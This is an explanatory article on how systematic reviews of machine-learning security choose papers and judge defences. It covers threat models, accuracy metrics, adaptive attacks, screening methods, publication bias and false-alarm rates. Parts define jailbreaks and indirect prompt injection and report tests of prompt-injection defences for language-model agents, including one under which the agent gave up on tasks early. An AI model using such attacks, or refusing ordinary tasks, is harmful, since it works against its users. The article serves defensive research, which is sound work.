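# How systematic reviews of machine-learning security select papers and judge tested defences

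## Reviews of machine-learning defences and their basic terms

Machine-learning security is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A defence is any method meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack; reviews also call it a "countermeasure" or "mitigation". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references in this field on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. Few practitioners can read that much, so they turn to reviews, which collect published defences, sort them and report which ones work. A systematic review does this using a stated procedure that someone else could repeat.

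*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) offers practitioners guidance on choosing and deploying defences. A security team that runs an image classifier to check identity photographs might find a defence with a high rating in a review, but it needs to know what the rating is based on. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives each defence one to three stars for strength, for complexity and for experimental setup, then averages them into a final score. A defence that someone has broken gets one star for strength. For complexity, one star means that the defence is easy to deploy and three that it requires a completely different model so, taken literally, a defence scores higher for being harder to deploy. A broken defence with three stars for complexity and three for setup averages 2.3, while an unbroken one with two stars for strength, one for complexity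 and two for setup averages 1.7. The team therefore can't use the average and has to look at the separate ratings, and first of all at the attack that the defence is supposed to stop.

### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or changing training data or by tampering with the model. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a small patch in the corner of an image.

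Other attacks seek information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This alone reveals something private if the data came from patients with a rare disease. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its architecture or parameters, often as a step towards a stronger attack.

Language models brought further types of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters to try to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. Prompt injection exploits applications that combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the developer. The attacker may type the text directly or plant it in a web page or document that the system reads later. The user is often the victim of this second, indirect form.

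NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim and prompt injection by its route, so a single attack can be both. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a reviewer who searches for only one will miss papers. NIST's codes for attack types help only partly, because evasion has the code NISTAML.022 but jailbreaks and direct prompt injection share NISTAML.018. NIST has announced an error on page x of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, where the index of codes begins, so anyone who labels papers with the codes should check the correction notice.

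A claim that a defence is effective is incomplete unless it specifies the type of attack, because protection against one attack often doesn't carry over to another. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This works against evasion but may do nothing against a backdoor introduced through poisoned data.

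### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and derive the attacker's strategy from these.

The attacker's goal may be to violate integrity (evade the system while it otherwise runs normally), availability (make the system useless to its legitimate users) or privacy. The goal also specifies which inputs the attacker cares about and which errors count as success. For example, an impostor who wants the photograph checker to mistake him for one particular customer is trying to violate integrity on one input, with one specific error.

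Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat marks a substitute that the attacker had to collect or guess. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm, but has to gather similar data and train a copy, has θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). An attacker who has only substitutes for all four has θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), but can still tell, for example, that a face-recognition system takes in pixels and learned from pictures of faces.

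Capability covers which data the attacker can alter (training and test data, or test data only) and which changes the application allows. Malware, for instance, must still work after the attacker disguises it. Φ(D_c) is the space of permitted modifications to D_c, the initial set of attack samples. The strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem, which is to find the samples in Φ(D_c) that best serve the goal, given θ. Researchers who test a defence try to solve this problem, and they may solve it poorly.

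The word "targeted" regularly causes confusion because papers define it differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" if it is aimed at particular inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack "targeted" if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give, but they use "targeted poisoning" to mean poisoning aimed at particular inputs. A reviewer who copies the word into a table without checking its meaning will mix up two different goals.

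Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as a level of access. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Black-box access means little or no knowledge, though the attacker can often send queries and see the outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Researchers run white-box tests to see how the system performs against a worst-case attacker.

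### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it handles correctly when an attacker may alter the inputs within stated limits. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Take 1,000 test photographs. The defended classifier gets 900 of them right when nobody interferes, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker now alters each of those 900 and makes the classifier fail on 360. It still gets 540 right, a robust accuracy of 54%. The attack success rate is 360 out of 900 attempts, or 40%, and the figures fit together:

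0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.54

An author who instead divides all 460 errors by 1,000 will report 46% for the same experiment. A reviewer has to check which denominator each paper used before comparing their results.

Robust accuracy covers every permitted alteration, but an experiment tries only some of them. If a second attack defeats another 180 of the 540 surviving photographs, the figure falls to 36%, even though the classifier has not changed. The figure a paper reports from an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true one. A certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, gives a lower bound. Robust accuracy also depends on the limits set on the attack. Biggio and Roli plot two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less robust as attacks get stronger.

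Evaluations of defences for language models usually measure the attack success rate, and they test general usefulness instead of clean accuracy. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that every evaluation needs to measure both attack success and usefulness, since a defence may stop attacks by damaging the model's basic abilities.

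### Static, known, weak and adaptive attacks

Reviews use several similar-sounding terms with different meanings to describe the attacks in a test. A static attack is one that the tester fixes in advance and does not change in response to the defence. One example is a set list of harmful prompts replayed against one defence after another. A standard optimisation attack with its usual settings is also static because, although it computes new inputs for each model, its procedure stays the same.

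A known attack was already public when the developers designed the defence, so they may have built the defence to stop it. A weak attack, whenever it was published, fails to find harmful inputs that exist within the threat model.

Both known and new attacks can be weak or strong. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many such steps, bringing the input back within the permitted limits after each one. Both have been public for years, but Projected Gradient Descent often finds adversarial examples that the Fast Gradient Sign Method misses. An attack that a team invents for its own paper may get stuck before it finds an adversarial example, which would make the defence look good.

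An adaptive attack is designed to target a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) describe their method in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They read the defence's paper for reasons it might still fail, then test those hypotheses in initial experiments. In most cases, they then write a new loss function (the quantity the attack tries to minimise) that the attack can make progress on, choose a method for minimising it, and repeat both steps using what they learned from failed attempts.

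White-box access and adaptive attacks are easy to confuse, especially because Vassilev and colleagues put adaptive attacks under their white-box heading. A tester can have access to every parameter of a model and still run a standard attack that isn't adapted to the defence. An adaptive attack can also be weak if the tester gives up early or misunderstands how the defence works.

### Kinds of review

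A narrative survey, such as Biggio and Roli's overview of ten years of research, describes a field using papers that its authors chose by their own judgement. A systematic review sets its procedure before selecting papers. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) follows a framework by Kitchenham with stages for planning, conducting and reporting. The review's protocol sets out the research questions, search strategy, selection criteria and data extraction method. Many systematic reviews also report how they screened papers according to PRISMA, a checklist from health research. A mapping study searches in a similar way but only sorts and counts the papers, for example by whether they cover poisoning, when they were published and what kinds of data they use. It usually does not assess whether the defences work.

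Security researchers also write "SoK" papers, short for "systematization of knowledge". These reorganise a field, typically around a new taxonomy, and some add experiments. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) divides jailbreak defences into detection and mitigation. Detection flags suspect inputs, outputs or internal states, while mitigation intervenes to neutralise the risk. The paper also includes a unified evaluation of attacks and defences. "Systematization" refers to the ordering of the material, so an SoK paper doesn't necessarily involve a systematic search.

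The label "systematic review" is a poor guide to how a published review chose its papers, so readers have to look for its search and selection rules. In *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) tabulated 16 earlier surveys and classed 15 as systematic reviews, including Biggio and Roli's. The limitation they listed for another of the 15 is that it covers a selective, small fraction of the attacks and defences. In a single abstract, Wu and colleagues announce a systematic review of "all existing defense paradigms" and, two sentences later, a review of "representative" methods.

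### The two judgements in every review

Every review of defences must judge which papers to include and what their tests show. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its selection began with three queries, run by hand on Google Scholar, and ended with 41 defence papers. It excludes work on jailbreaking agents. It includes defences for language models in general, on the assumption that they extend smoothly to agents (systems in which a model also takes actions through tools). A team with an agent to protect should know that some of the 41 papers were included on this assumption.

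A careful search for papers does not improve the tests in them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of publishing defences that passed tests against relatively weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Jia and colleagues found that earlier studies of prompt-injection defences had not combined existing attacks, adaptive attacks and a check on usefulness, and that the defences did worse than reported when tested in all three ways. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, tested thirteen defences closely but took papers only from three leading conferences and included only one defence when two shared an idea. Their results therefore don't show what share of all published defences would fail.

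Some researchers think the suspicion has gone too far. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) blames early failures for a community that has become "overly distrustful" of new attempts. It describes a defence that a peer reviewer dismissed as a clever form of gradient masking, a property that makes gradient-based attacks fail although harmful inputs still exist. The defence's authors had already tried an adaptive attack, and when they asked how to design a better one, they got no reply. The complaint seems fair, because suspicion without an attack is not a break. A break is a published demonstration that a defence fails within the threat model it claimed to cover. But the lack of a break doesn't make a defence strong. A reviewer can record which attacks people ran and how hard they tried, and state that the rest is unknown.

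## How reviewers search for and select papers

Reviewers choose papers in stages. They write a question, turn it into a search string, run the string in one or more databases and delete the duplicates. They then screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and follow citations to find papers that the database search missed. At any stage, reviewers can miss a paper that presents a working defence or one that breaks a defence, so readers need to know how many papers were excluded at each stage and why.

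The usual template for reporting a review's search and selection is PRISMA. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items for reviewers to report. Reviewers should state their eligibility criteria, name every source and the date they last searched it, and give the full search strategy for each database. They should also say how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. Page and colleagues intended PRISMA to guide reporting, not the conduct of a review, and they warn against using it to assess a review's quality. A review can follow PRISMA and still have a poor search, though readers are more likely to notice. Page and colleagues designed PRISMA mainly for studies of health interventions, but they think many of the items apply elsewhere.

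Reviewers should write their rules in a protocol before they see the papers, or they may end up fitting the rules to papers they already have. In PeerJ's *Review History* of one 2022 survey, a referee complained that the survey did not properly describe its protocol or inclusion criteria, and the editor asked for a systematic approach. The revised survey arrived five weeks later, and the editor accepted it a week after that. Five weeks may be enough time to repeat a search, but it is also enough to write a protocol around the existing papers, and readers of the finished article might not be able to tell which happened.

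### The question and the search string

Reviewers often split a question into population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context. For the team that checks identity photographs, the population is image classifiers and the intervention is any defence against evasion. The comparison is the same classifier without the defence, and the outcomes are robust and clean accuracy. The context is an attacker who can submit photographs but can't see the model's parameters. Reviewers use each part to search for papers or to reject them. If they leave out the outcome, for example, they have no grounds for rejecting a paper that proposes a defence but never tests it against an attack.

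*LLM in the Middle* addresses a much broader question, about the major threats to real-world systems built on language models and how to mitigate them. Its search string is also broad, matching any paper that contains one of six terms for the model, such as "ChatGPT" or "Chatbot\*", and one of sixteen terms for security, such as "Risk\*" or "Backdoor\*" (the asterisk stands for any ending). Common words like "risk" and "security" find most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, which the reviewers then have to remove by hand.

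In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) used narrower search strings to find work on models that run on phones and other small devices. They ran one query for attacks and another for defences, then pooled the results. They found that about a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, but no defence paper addresses them.

The search terms limit how far a reader can trust this finding. The defence query includes "obfuscation", "differential privacy" and "trusted execution" (running code in a protected area of the processor), but not "robust" or "adversarial training". The attack query includes "adversarial" and could have picked up those defences too, but a paper that described its defence only as robustness to perturbed inputs would match neither query. Both queries also require one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML",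 so a paper that used only "smartphone" or "embedded system" would not appear. Tsiatsikas and colleagues themselves describe an earlier survey that considered adversarial training viable on very small devices. The gap may well be real, but their review directly shows only that no paper on such a defence matched their queries and passed their criteria.

Reviewers can catch some of these problems early by listing papers they already know belong in the review and checking that the search string finds them. Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, points out that an automated search is no better than its string. In his example, the database search for a review of software projects spread across several countries missed a relevant paper because its authors had written "cross-continent". Terms also vary in machine-learning security. A defence that cleans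 inputs before they reach the model might appear under "purification", "input transformation" or "sanitization", and "defence" is also spelled "defense".

### Databases and duplicates

No single database contains every paper. Wohlin describes a review in which a manual search found 20 relevant papers and a later database search found 33 more. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched only Scopus, an index of published research. *LLM in the Middle* used the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Google Scholar and arXiv, so its search could also find preprints. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used nine sources, including these four.

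Chen and colleagues searched more databases than *LLM in the Middle* but started screening with only 210 unique records, compared with 2,003. Their topic is somewhat narrower, but their search string includes common words such as "bias", "defense" and "benchmark", and Google Scholar was among their sources. They report that they did not keep the number of hits from each database or the number of duplicates, so nobody can now work out whether the nine searches really returned so little or whether the team took only the first few pages of results. Saving the unfiltered results would have taken almost no effort and would have answered this question.

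Removing duplicates can be difficult because the same study may appear in several documents. Page and colleagues distinguish a study (the research itself) from a report (a document about it) and a record (a title or abstract in a database). If a team posts a defence as a preprint, presents it at a conference and later extends it for a journal, that is one study with three reports, each of which may have records in several databases. Reviewers can safely delete extra records of the same report, but deleting a report may lose results, because the journal version might include a stronger attack or give a lower robust accuracy than the conference version.

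Software usually finds duplicates by matching titles. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, converted titles to lower case and removed punctuation and extra spaces before comparing them. This works unless a paper's title changed between the preprint and the conference version, in which case reviewers count the same defence twice. It is safest to count each study once, list all its reports under it and note which version each figure comes from.

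### Screening

*LLM in the Middle* found 2,217 records and removed 214 duplicates, which left 2,003. The reviewers excluded 1,487 of these by title and another 80 by abstract, so about 95% of the rejections at this stage were based on the title alone. Rejecting a paper by title is reasonable when it is clearly about something else, but the usual advice is to keep a paper when in doubt, because abstracts in computing are often poor and titles are even less informative.

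The reviewers then read the remaining 436 papers in full. They set aside 81 that were themselves reviews, and dropped 93 as only tangentially relevant and 106 as lacking substantial discussion. That left 156 papers, and they found 42 more through citations, for a total of 198.

*LLM in the Middle* excluded 106 papers for lacking substantial discussion, but it does not define that term and describes the step as a "subjective analysis conducted by the authors". Someone who repeated the review with the same search string and databases could select a very different set of papers, since the 106 equal more than two thirds of the 156 that were kept. Under this rule, a reviewer could also easily reject a paper that breaks a defence, because it may need only two pages to describe the attack and give the new accuracy. A better rule would be one that a second person could apply, such as "the paper states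 a threat model and reports at least one measurement under attack".

Tsiatsikas and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 260 unique records, kept 90, and included 61 after full-text review (17 on attacks and 44 on defences). To be included, a paper had to present a technical contribution with an experimental evaluation, clearly define its threat model or defence objective, and report quantitative results that support its claims. They used these quality criteria to exclude papers, whereas some reviewers keep weak papers and give them a low score. Applying the criteria still takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether results "support" a claim. The review reports only the total number of full-text exclusions, 29, so readers can't tell how many papers each criterion excluded.

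Chen and colleagues excluded 28 papers at full text, giving a reason for each. Eight were about general machine-learning attacks or defences, six were about systems or targets other than language models, and two were too old. The remaining 12 were general works on governance or trustworthy AI, or described datasets and benchmarks unrelated to security. A reader who disagrees with the first reason, perhaps because a general defence might also protect a language model, can tell that it wrongly excluded eight papers at most.

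At the other extreme, Shayea, Zabil and colleagues (2025) read 628 papers in full for *Strategies for protection against adversarial attacks in AI models* and excluded 577 of them, explaining only that these did not meet the inclusion criteria. Readers therefore cannot check these exclusions, the largest decision in the review.

| Review | Sources searched | Unique records | Read in full | Included |
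|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM in the Middle* | 4 | 2,003 | 436 | 198 (42 from citations) |
| Tsiatsikas and colleagues | 1 | 260 | 90 | 61 |
| Chen and colleagues | 9 | 210 | 122 | 94 |
| Shayea and colleagues | 4 | 1,701 | 628 | 51 |

Shayea and colleagues kept 3% of their unique records and Chen and colleagues kept 45%, mostly because their searches brought in different amounts of irrelevant material. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of rigour. The reasons for exclusion are much more informative. *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram* (2021), a template by Page and colleagues, has a separate line for each reason and its count. Under the PRISMA checklist, reviewers should also cite papers that seem to qualify but were excluded, and explain why.

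### Two screeners and Cohen's kappa

In Chen and colleagues' review, two authors screened the titles and abstracts independently, then discussed their disagreements. A third author decided the cases they could not settle. Shayea and colleagues left disagreements to the corresponding author. The method section of *LLM in the Middle* does not specify how many people judged each paper.

Reviewers can measure how consistently two screeners apply the rules. Suppose both screen the same 200 abstracts. They include the same 30, exclude the same 140, and each include 15 that the other excludes. They agree on 170 out of 200, so the observed agreement is 0.85.

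That sounds good, but most abstracts are irrelevant, and two people who reject almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each screener included 45 of the 200 abstracts (22.5%) and excluded 155 (77.5%). If they had made their choices at random in these proportions, they would both have included a paper 0.225 × 0.225 = 5.1% of the time and both excluded it 0.775 × 0.775 = 60.1% of the time. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore about 0.65. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

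κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a common scale, 0.57 counts as "moderate". The raw numbers are perhaps more worrying, because both screeners wanted only 30 of the 60 papers that at least one of them wanted to include. If one screener had worked alone, 15 papers that the other wanted would have been left out without anyone noticing.

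Reviewers should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements, because discussion removes the disagreements it is meant to measure. They can also calculate it on a small trial batch and rewrite any rule that the two screeners read differently. Chen and colleagues describe their screening well but give no kappa in their account of the method, so we don't know how often the third author had to settle a disagreement. Even when kappa is high, two screeners from the same group may share a bias. If both believe that a short preprint can't be a serious contribution, they will both reject short preprints that break a defence.

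### Screening with active learning

Programs such as ASReview, an open-source tool from Utrecht University, can reduce the work of reading 2,000 abstracts twice. The reviewer first labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant. The program trains a classifier on the words in these records, ranks the rest and shows the reviewer a record that is likely to be relevant. After the reviewer labels it, the program updates the ranking and shows another. This is called active learning because the program chooses which record the reviewer labels next. If it works well, the reviewer finds most of the relevant papers early.

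The reviewer can't easily tell when to stop, because the only way to know how many relevant papers remain is to read the rest, which is the work the program was supposed to save. One popular rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, say 100. But the program ranks papers by their similarity to those already found, so a group of relevant papers with unusual vocabulary could all be near the bottom of the list. If the first examples are all about adversarial training, a paper on detecting attacks from a chip's power consumption may come so late that the reviewer stops before reaching it.

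A random sample of the unread records provides a better check. Suppose a reviewer has read 600 of 2,000 records and found 150 relevant papers, none of them in the last 100 records. She then reads 300 of the remaining 1,400, chosen at random, and finds no relevant papers. At the usual 95% confidence level, she still can't rule out that 12 relevant papers remain, in which case she has found 150 out of 162, or about 93%.

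Whether 93% is enough depends on the review's question. The missing papers would hardly change a mapping study that counts papers by topic, but if one of them breaks a defence that the review recommends, the recommendation is wrong. Reviewers who use such a tool should report the stopping rule and the result of any sample. The PRISMA flow diagram separates records excluded by people from those excluded by automation tools, and records that nobody read belong in the second group.

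### Following citations

Many reviewers finish by following citations, which Wohlin calls snowballing. He recommends it as an addition to database searches and a possible alternative to them. The reviewer begins with a start set of papers that definitely belong in the review. In backward snowballing, she checks the title, venue and authors for each entry in a paper's reference list, then looks at where the text cites it, and opens the cited paper only if it still looks promising. In forward snowballing, she uses Google Scholar to find later papers that cite the paper she started from. In the next round, she does the same with every new paper she has included. When a round finds nothing new, Wohlin suggests writing to the most active researchers in the area to ask what is missing.

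The start set matters because following citations only finds papers connected to it. Wohlin warns that research communities can form clusters that never cite each other, and recommends a start set that covers different communities, publishers, years and authors. A review of defences against poisoning might begin with papers from computer vision, malware detection and language models, since authors in one of these areas may not read work from the others.

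*LLM in the Middle* added 42 papers, 21% of its final list, by following citations backwards, which is a lot for a search with such a broad string. The reviewers did not also search forwards for later papers that cite the ones they included. A paper that breaks a defence is published after the defence, so it won't appear in the defence paper's references. A later paper in the set might cite the break, but a forward search on every included defence is a safer way to find it.

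### What the eligibility criteria leave out

Reviewers need criteria to keep the work manageable, but every criterion removes some kinds of evidence more than others. For example, Tsiatsikas and colleagues required peer review. This filters out careless work, but successful attacks on defences often appear as preprints or short notes, because an attack on a single defence may be too small for a conference paper. A reviewer who applies the rule to every paper could include a defence published at a conference and exclude the preprint showing that it fails. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also limited their Scopus search to articles and conference papers, which excluded notes, letters and errata because Scopus files them as other document types.

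Preprints matter for new defences as well. Chen and colleagues reviewed 94 papers, and a strict peer-review requirement would have excluded the 31 that were preprints. They attribute the number of preprints to the speed of research on agents and on systems that retrieve documents. They say they replaced some preprints on these topics with "peer-reviewed alternatives", but they don't say whether these were published versions of the same papers or different papers. A sensible compromise is to require peer review for papers that propose defences but accept any document that reports breaking one, as long as it gives enough detail for the reviewer to check that the attack stayed within the defence's threat model.

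The effect of language restrictions is harder to assess. Chen et al., Shayea et al. and Tsiatsikas et al. all excluded papers that weren't in English, without reporting how many. Even an exact count would understate the loss, because English search strings will already have missed most non-English papers.

Some reviewers accept only papers from the best venues. Shayea and colleagues required "reputable" journals or conference proceedings without listing which ones qualified. The choice of venue can considerably change the balance of attack and defence papers that a review finds. Among the papers Zhang classified, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, had 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had only 0.82. A reviewer who searched only security conferences might therefore conclude that few people work on defences.

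If a review only includes defences with public code, other people can run and attack them. But this requirement favours academic teams over companies, which may be unable to release their systems. A defence without public code is hard to test, so it may remain unbroken only because nobody could try to break it. It is better to include such defences and record that the code is missing.

Searches of academic databases also leave out most commercial products. The referee in PeerJ's review history objected that many commercial tools never appear in scientific papers. Reviewers can look for these tools in grey literature, which comes from outside the usual academic publishers and includes technical reports, product documentation and company blogs. Its quality varies widely, and a vendor has an incentive to describe its own product favourably. But a review without products may miss most of the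 options for a security team that has to buy something. It is also useful for the team to know when reviewers found no independent test of a product.

### Attack papers, defence papers and publication bias

Even a perfect search finds only what people have written up. Zhang tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence papers by sorting the papers cited in 16 SoK papers. After removing repeats, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. For 15 other surveys that cite both kinds, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

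The second figure overstates the gap, because an average of ratios gives a lot of weight to a few lopsided surveys. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. The first figure also depends heavily on which SoK papers Zhang chose. One of them, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The overall ratio, counting repeats, is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box paper and rises to 1.92 without the certified-defences paper. Attack papers do seem to outnumber defence papers, but the size of the surplus is uncertain. Some of the surplus may also help reviewers, because Zhang's rules would count a paper as an attack if its main contribution is to break a defence.

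Zhang's explanation is that the field holds defence papers to a stricter standard than attack papers. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less accurate. Anyone who tests a defence this strictly is likely to find a weakness, and a paper that reports one is harder to publish.

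This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it because they show which papers others cited, not how many defence papers researchers submitted or why reviewers rejected them. The reason may instead be that attack papers are quicker to write. Zhang also considers the view that a young field needs to understand attacks before it can build defences, but replies that the gap grew as the field matured. That is a fair point about areas such as adversarial examples, where attacks are already well understood.

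If strict testing does make publication harder, the effect on a review could be large. Suppose 100 teams each build a defence, and 20 of the defences work. Half of the teams use a weak test, which every defence passes, and the other half use a strict test, which only the working defences pass. If the working defences are split evenly between the two halves, the first half produces 50 apparent successes and the second half produces 10. If journals publish only successes, a reviewer who finds every published paper will see 60 papers and a success rate of 100%, but only 20 of those 60 defences work. The weak test was used in 50 of the 60 papers, although only half of the teams used it.

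Publication bias can also make defences look worse than they are. If an experienced team spent a month attacking a defence and failed, that would be some of the best possible evidence for the defence. But failed attacks are difficult to publish, so the team would probably move on to an easier target. The literature then contains the successful breaks and few of the failed attempts. Companies may add to the problem by keeping effective defences secret, which Zhang gives as one reason for the shortage of defence papers.

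The two biases affect different defences, so they don't cancel out. The first favours new defences that nobody has examined, and the second counts against defences that several teams have tried and failed to break. PRISMA includes an item on the risk of bias from missing results, but the statistical checks that medical reviewers use for this compare similar measurements across many studies, and defence papers rarely share the same attack, dataset and limits. A reviewer can instead ask each defence's developers, and people known for breaking defences, about unpublished attempts to break it. An email reporting a failed attack is weak evidence on its own, and the reviewer should record who tried, with what access and for how long.

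## Feasibility as a selection criterion

A reviewer can also select defences by feasibility, meaning whether someone could build and run the defence with an acceptable amount of time, money and other resources. The acceptable amount depends on the system. An extra two seconds per photograph hardly matters to a bank that checks identity photographs overnight, but it matters a lot at an airport gate. A defence is therefore feasible for a particular deployment if it stays within all of that deployment's limits.

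Because the limits differ, reviewers need to record the separate costs instead of a label such as "practical". They can look for seven items in each paper:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Training cost | Extra computing time and data, and whether the model needs retraining |
| Delay | Extra time per query, with the model and hardware used |
| Usefulness | Clean accuracy or task success, with and without the defence |
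| False alarms | Share of harmless inputs flagged, and what those inputs were |
| Access | Whether the defence needs the model's parameters or internal states |
| Code | Whether it is public, runs and gives the published results |
| Compatibility | Changes to the rest of the system, and effects on other defences |

### Computing costs and usefulness

Adversarial training can take much longer than ordinary training, which computes one gradient for each batch of examples. Creating adversarial examples with ten steps of Projected Gradient Descent requires ten more gradients per batch, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* marks four of its 41 defences as requiring fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but does not report how many hours this takes or how much it costs. When a paper omits these figures, a reviewer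 can sometimes estimate them by counting the gradients that the training procedure requires.

Of the same 41 defences, 33 also need extra computing every time someone uses the system, and 18 of these call another language model. The review measured the resource use of eight defences on an agent that ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figures below are percentages of what the undefended agent used. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

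| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text-level defences | 94–105% | 97–107% | 94–108% |
| Tool Filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |

The text-level defences change only the wording around the untrusted text, for example by adding markers. Task Shield uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and these checks made the agent take three times as long.

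Progent restricts which tools the agent may use, and the agent ran faster with it than without any defence. But the agent's task success without an attack fell below 0.3. The review attributes the speed to early refusals, since an agent that gives up on a task finishes sooner. This can't be the full explanation for Progent, because the agent used slightly more tokens with it than without a defence. A reviewer who recorded only the delay would have rated Progent as having the lowest overhead of the eight defences.

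How useful a defence appears also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. If a user asks an agent to read a configuration file and follow its instructions, a defence that makes the agent ignore all instructions in files will block prompt injection but also stop the agent from doing the job. In all five earlier benchmarks that the review examined, the user's prompt specifies every task completely, so this kind of defence doesn't make the agent less useful on them. The review concludes that 34 of the 41 defences can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way. This is slightly harsh, because the review's own table marks a few of the 34 as able to do so with a person's help.

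None of the eight tested defences combined strong, explainable protection with high usefulness and a short delay. Progent and Melon almost completely stopped attacks that made the agent call an unauthorised tool, but did much less against attacks that led it to use a permitted tool with false data or for a false reason. The text-level defences added almost no overhead and left the agent about as useful as before, but they gave little protection. These results come from one small model and a fifth of the defences in the review, so they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

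### False alarms

Defences that detect attacks have another cost, which is easy to underestimate when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. That gives 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

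95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Someone who investigates every alarm will find one attack in about 106 alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

The same thing happens with published detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector has a precision of 89% if one input in ten is an attack, but 7% if one in 1,000 is. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was above 0.98 because the test data contained far more attacks than real traffic would.

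Since nobody knows the rate of attacks, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, its false-alarm rate must also be ten times lower to keep about the same precision. The defence could also check only high-value decisions, such as payments, where attacks probably make up a larger share of the traffic.

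A reviewer also has to note whether a false-alarm rate is per output or per task, because a low rate per output can still disrupt many tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks each detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless outputs, since a detector may screen every output that an agent receives from its tools. If an agent reads 20 harmless outputs during one task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

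The choice of harmless inputs can matter even more. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of defences on ten ordinary websites, with and without a cookie banner. The defence DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs with a browser-use agent but in only 5 of 60 with a computer-use agent. None of the dedicated detectors raised any, but zero alarms in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, which would be far too high for a busy service.

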